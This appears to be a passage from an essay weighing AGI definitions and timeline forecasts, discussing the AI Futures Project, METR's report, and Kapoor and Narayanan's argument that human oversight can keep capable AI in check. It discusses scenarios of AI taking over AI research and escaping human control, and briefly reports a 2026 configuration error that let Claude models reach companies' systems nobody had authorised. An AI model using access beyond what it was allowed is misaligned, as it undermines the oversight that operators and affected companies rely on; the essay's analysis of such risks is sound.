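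The same machines can count as AGI under one definition but not another. In 2025, some commentators thought o3 was already AGI. That October, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) estimated in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that AI was only about halfway to AGI. Some proposed definitions require a body. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* mentions the "coffee test", which requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make coffee. Antena 3 reports that Henry Papadatos, who runs the French organisation SaferAI, told the Guardian that the term AGI made sense from a distance, when AI systems were narrow and played chess or Go, but means less now that they are fairly general.

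Forecasts can also be about different events. thezvi lists several that people call a "timeline", including the time until somebody builds a system, until it affects the physical world, until people can no longer change the outcome, and until everyone is dead. Each may come long after the one before, or never, so using a forecast for the first as a forecast for the last requires an argument for every stage between them.

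The AI Futures Project mostly avoids these mistakes. It defines its superhuman AI researcher by the ability that is supposed to start the explosion, so its forecast date and its warning apply to the same system. It is less careful about the next stage, which Lifland and colleagues describe in one place as AI that can automate all white-collar work and in another as AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks. Epoch AI's trial showed that a model can do very well on separate tasks and still fall short of an employee, so a forecast for AI that meets the second description may be too early for the first.

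### Whether the case for extreme risk relied on the tests

People who warn of extreme risk can reply that careful versions of their argument never relied on chatbots or examinations. This is true of the AI Futures Project, whose reply to Kapoor and Narayanan rests on self-improvement. The project expected self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and to produce models that make present limits irrelevant. The November forecast is likewise based on the speed of AI research. Neither treats success in conversation, pronoun questions or a professional examination as the trigger.

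The reply also applies to Good and Turing, but not to Kurzweil, who linked upheaval to the Turing test. The lack of upheaval is evidence against Kurzweil's view. It may also be evidence against Bostrom's remark about language, if GPT-4.5 understood language as well as an adult does.

The calm after the tests is nearly irrelevant to the arguments based on self-improvement, because those arguments didn't imply upheaval in those years. For the same reason, their supporters can't claim that the passed tests confirm the danger. They need separate evidence that AI will take over AI research, that this will quickly produce much more capable systems, and that people will then fail to control them. METR's report supports the first of these claims but provides much less evidence about the last.

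Past forecasts are a reason for caution about the later steps. In 2021 Kokotajlo published predictions for the years up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology eerily accurate, but say that those about its effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and that he conceded this. The AI Futures Project can cite the $800 million in contracts that the US Defense Department signed with AI companies in 2025, more than a year earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. The group's argument depends mainly on what AI companies, governments and armed forces do, rather than on how quickly ordinary businesses adopt AI.

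Kapoor and Narayanan's deeper objection rests on a distinction between a system's capability and its power, which depends on what people allow it to do. A model that can prove theorems has no power over a bank unless somebody connects it to the bank's systems. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that people can keep AI under human oversight however capable it becomes, and that businesses have good commercial reasons to do so.

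The distinction is sound, but it makes safety depend on people building the environment they meant to build. In 2026, a configuration error let Claude models reach real companies' systems, which nobody had decided to allow. A less capable model would have done less with the same connection, so better oversight becomes more important as models improve, because mistakes in it can do more harm.

Members of the AI Futures Project think there is little time to find such mistakes. After METR's report, Eli Lifland wrote that he was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. This was a fear, not the outcome he thought most likely, so a 2027 without upheaval would not by itself prove him wrong. But it would count against his group's forecast. Unlike most predictions about the classic tests, that forecast includes a date and a specific ability to look for.
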